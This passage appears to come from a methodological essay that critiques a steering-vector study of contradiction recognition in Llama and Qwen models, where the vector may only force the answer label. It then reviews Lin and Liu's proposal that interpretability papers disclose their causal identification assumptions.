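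Of the 18 models compared on the benchmark, 12 recognised fewer than 1% of contradictions. The main test used the small Llama model, which recognised none. Its steering vector came from successes and failures that coincided with the model's answer, but the paper describes these two groups inconsistently. According to the main text, the successes were nearly all entailment items and the failures nearly all contradictions. According to an appendix, both groups were contradictions, 100 that the model got right after seeing worked examples and 100 that it got wrong without them. The first account implies that the vector would push towards "entailment", but it did the opposite, so the second is probably right. In that case, the confounder is the answer word, and the worked examples may also have contributed.

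In this test, the vector repaired every contradiction but cut accuracy on the entailment rules from 99.6% to 40.4%. The 40.4% figure varied by less than one percentage point across five random samples of 500 items.

The collapse in accuracy doesn't depend on how the vector was built. A vector from the first principal component of the activations cut accuracy on the entailment rules to 44.2%. On ordinary sentence pairs from MNLI, a standard inference dataset, a vector built from the model's failures on those pairs cut accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4%. All these figures are for the same steering strength, which may be too high.

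The comparison intervention added a constant of 3 to the logit of the answer word. It matched the vector when used with the gate, but when applied everywhere it made 5,196 correct answers wrong and left overall accuracy at 68.3%, slightly below the 69.6% without any intervention. On three other reasoning benchmarks of 100 questions each, the vector and the constant gave identical accuracy.

For Llama, that last result is weaker than it sounds. The vector made the model answer "contradiction" to every question on these benchmarks, and any two interventions that force a single answer must score the same. Yuan and Vlachos also chose the constant to match the vector's effect on the logits, so some similarity is by design. The outputs still agreed almost perfectly when the model sampled its replies at random (kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement), which is better evidence that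 the vector does nothing more than the constant does.

Yuan and Vlachos say that their evidence from a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters is weaker. The model got only 45.2% of the entailment items right, far below the 95% that the test requires. Its vector raised this to 74.2% and cut the number of false contradictions from 270 to 129. Because the right answer to all these items is "entailment", the gain could reflect either better reasoning or a push towards "entailment", the reverse of the Llama result. Yuan and Vlachos read it as a push, but they also report that the vector repaired every contradiction when they applied it only to those rules, which such a push shouldn't do.

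Mapping Llama's vector into Qwen's activations with a learned linear map raised accuracy from 6.2% to 96.6%, while a random map had no effect. The paper interprets this to mean that the two models represent the answer words similarly, but they could give the same result if they shared a direction for sound reasoning.

In an open model, it is simple to check directly whether a late-layer vector only favours one word, by measuring its cosine with the difference between the output directions of "contradiction" and "entailment". If it does, the cosine should be high. Yuan and Vlachos call the vector and this difference collinear but leave measuring the cosine to future work.

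Testing cross-rule transfer does not require access to the weights. It can reveal a label override because the rules it tests use the same two answers as the failing task. Unrelated trivia questions would not have revealed the override, because "contradiction" is not a plausible answer to them.

### Stating the assumptions in advance

Each of these tests checks an assumption that researchers could state before running the experiment. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose that researchers state their assumptions in advance, as economists do. For activation patching, these include that the patch activates no dormant pathway, that the chosen components account for every causal path, and that the score captures the behaviour being studied.

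One proposal is for papers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. A numbered section in the main text would list the assumptions and the evidence for each. Researchers would test each core assumption, show how the result changes without it, or say what finding would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

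Lin and Liu first audited ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None tested whether an assumption was false, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it supported a causal claim, and three others did so in part.

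One person coded Lin and Liu's audit, and the papers weren't a random sample. Lin and Liu also misdescribe the paper by Makelov and colleagues, which they call the most self-aware of the ten. They write that an orthogonal direction produced the same change as the apparent feature direction, but the illusion comes from combining two orthogonal directions that have no effect separately.

In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They again found no dedicated section, but an abstract can't show whether the full paper has one. The coders agreed on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases, little better than chance (a kappa of 0.26). Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers that relied on a score in place of an assumption, depending on how they settled the disagreements. They say these counts are sensitive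 to the coding rules and don't offer them as estimates for the whole field.

They also answer the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, replying that the rule covers only papers that use causal language. They answer the objection that formal disclosure is premature by saying that they aren't imposing a particular causal framework, only asking authors to state the assumptions their interventions already rely on.

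The remaining objection, that authors would paste in boilerplate, is harder to answer. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones, but reviewers can't easily do that from the wording. Requiring authors to test an assumption is more useful than requiring them to list it. Anyone can write "we assume that the vector acts on the model's reasoning," but applying the vector to 500 questions that the model already answers correctly could show that the assumption is false.
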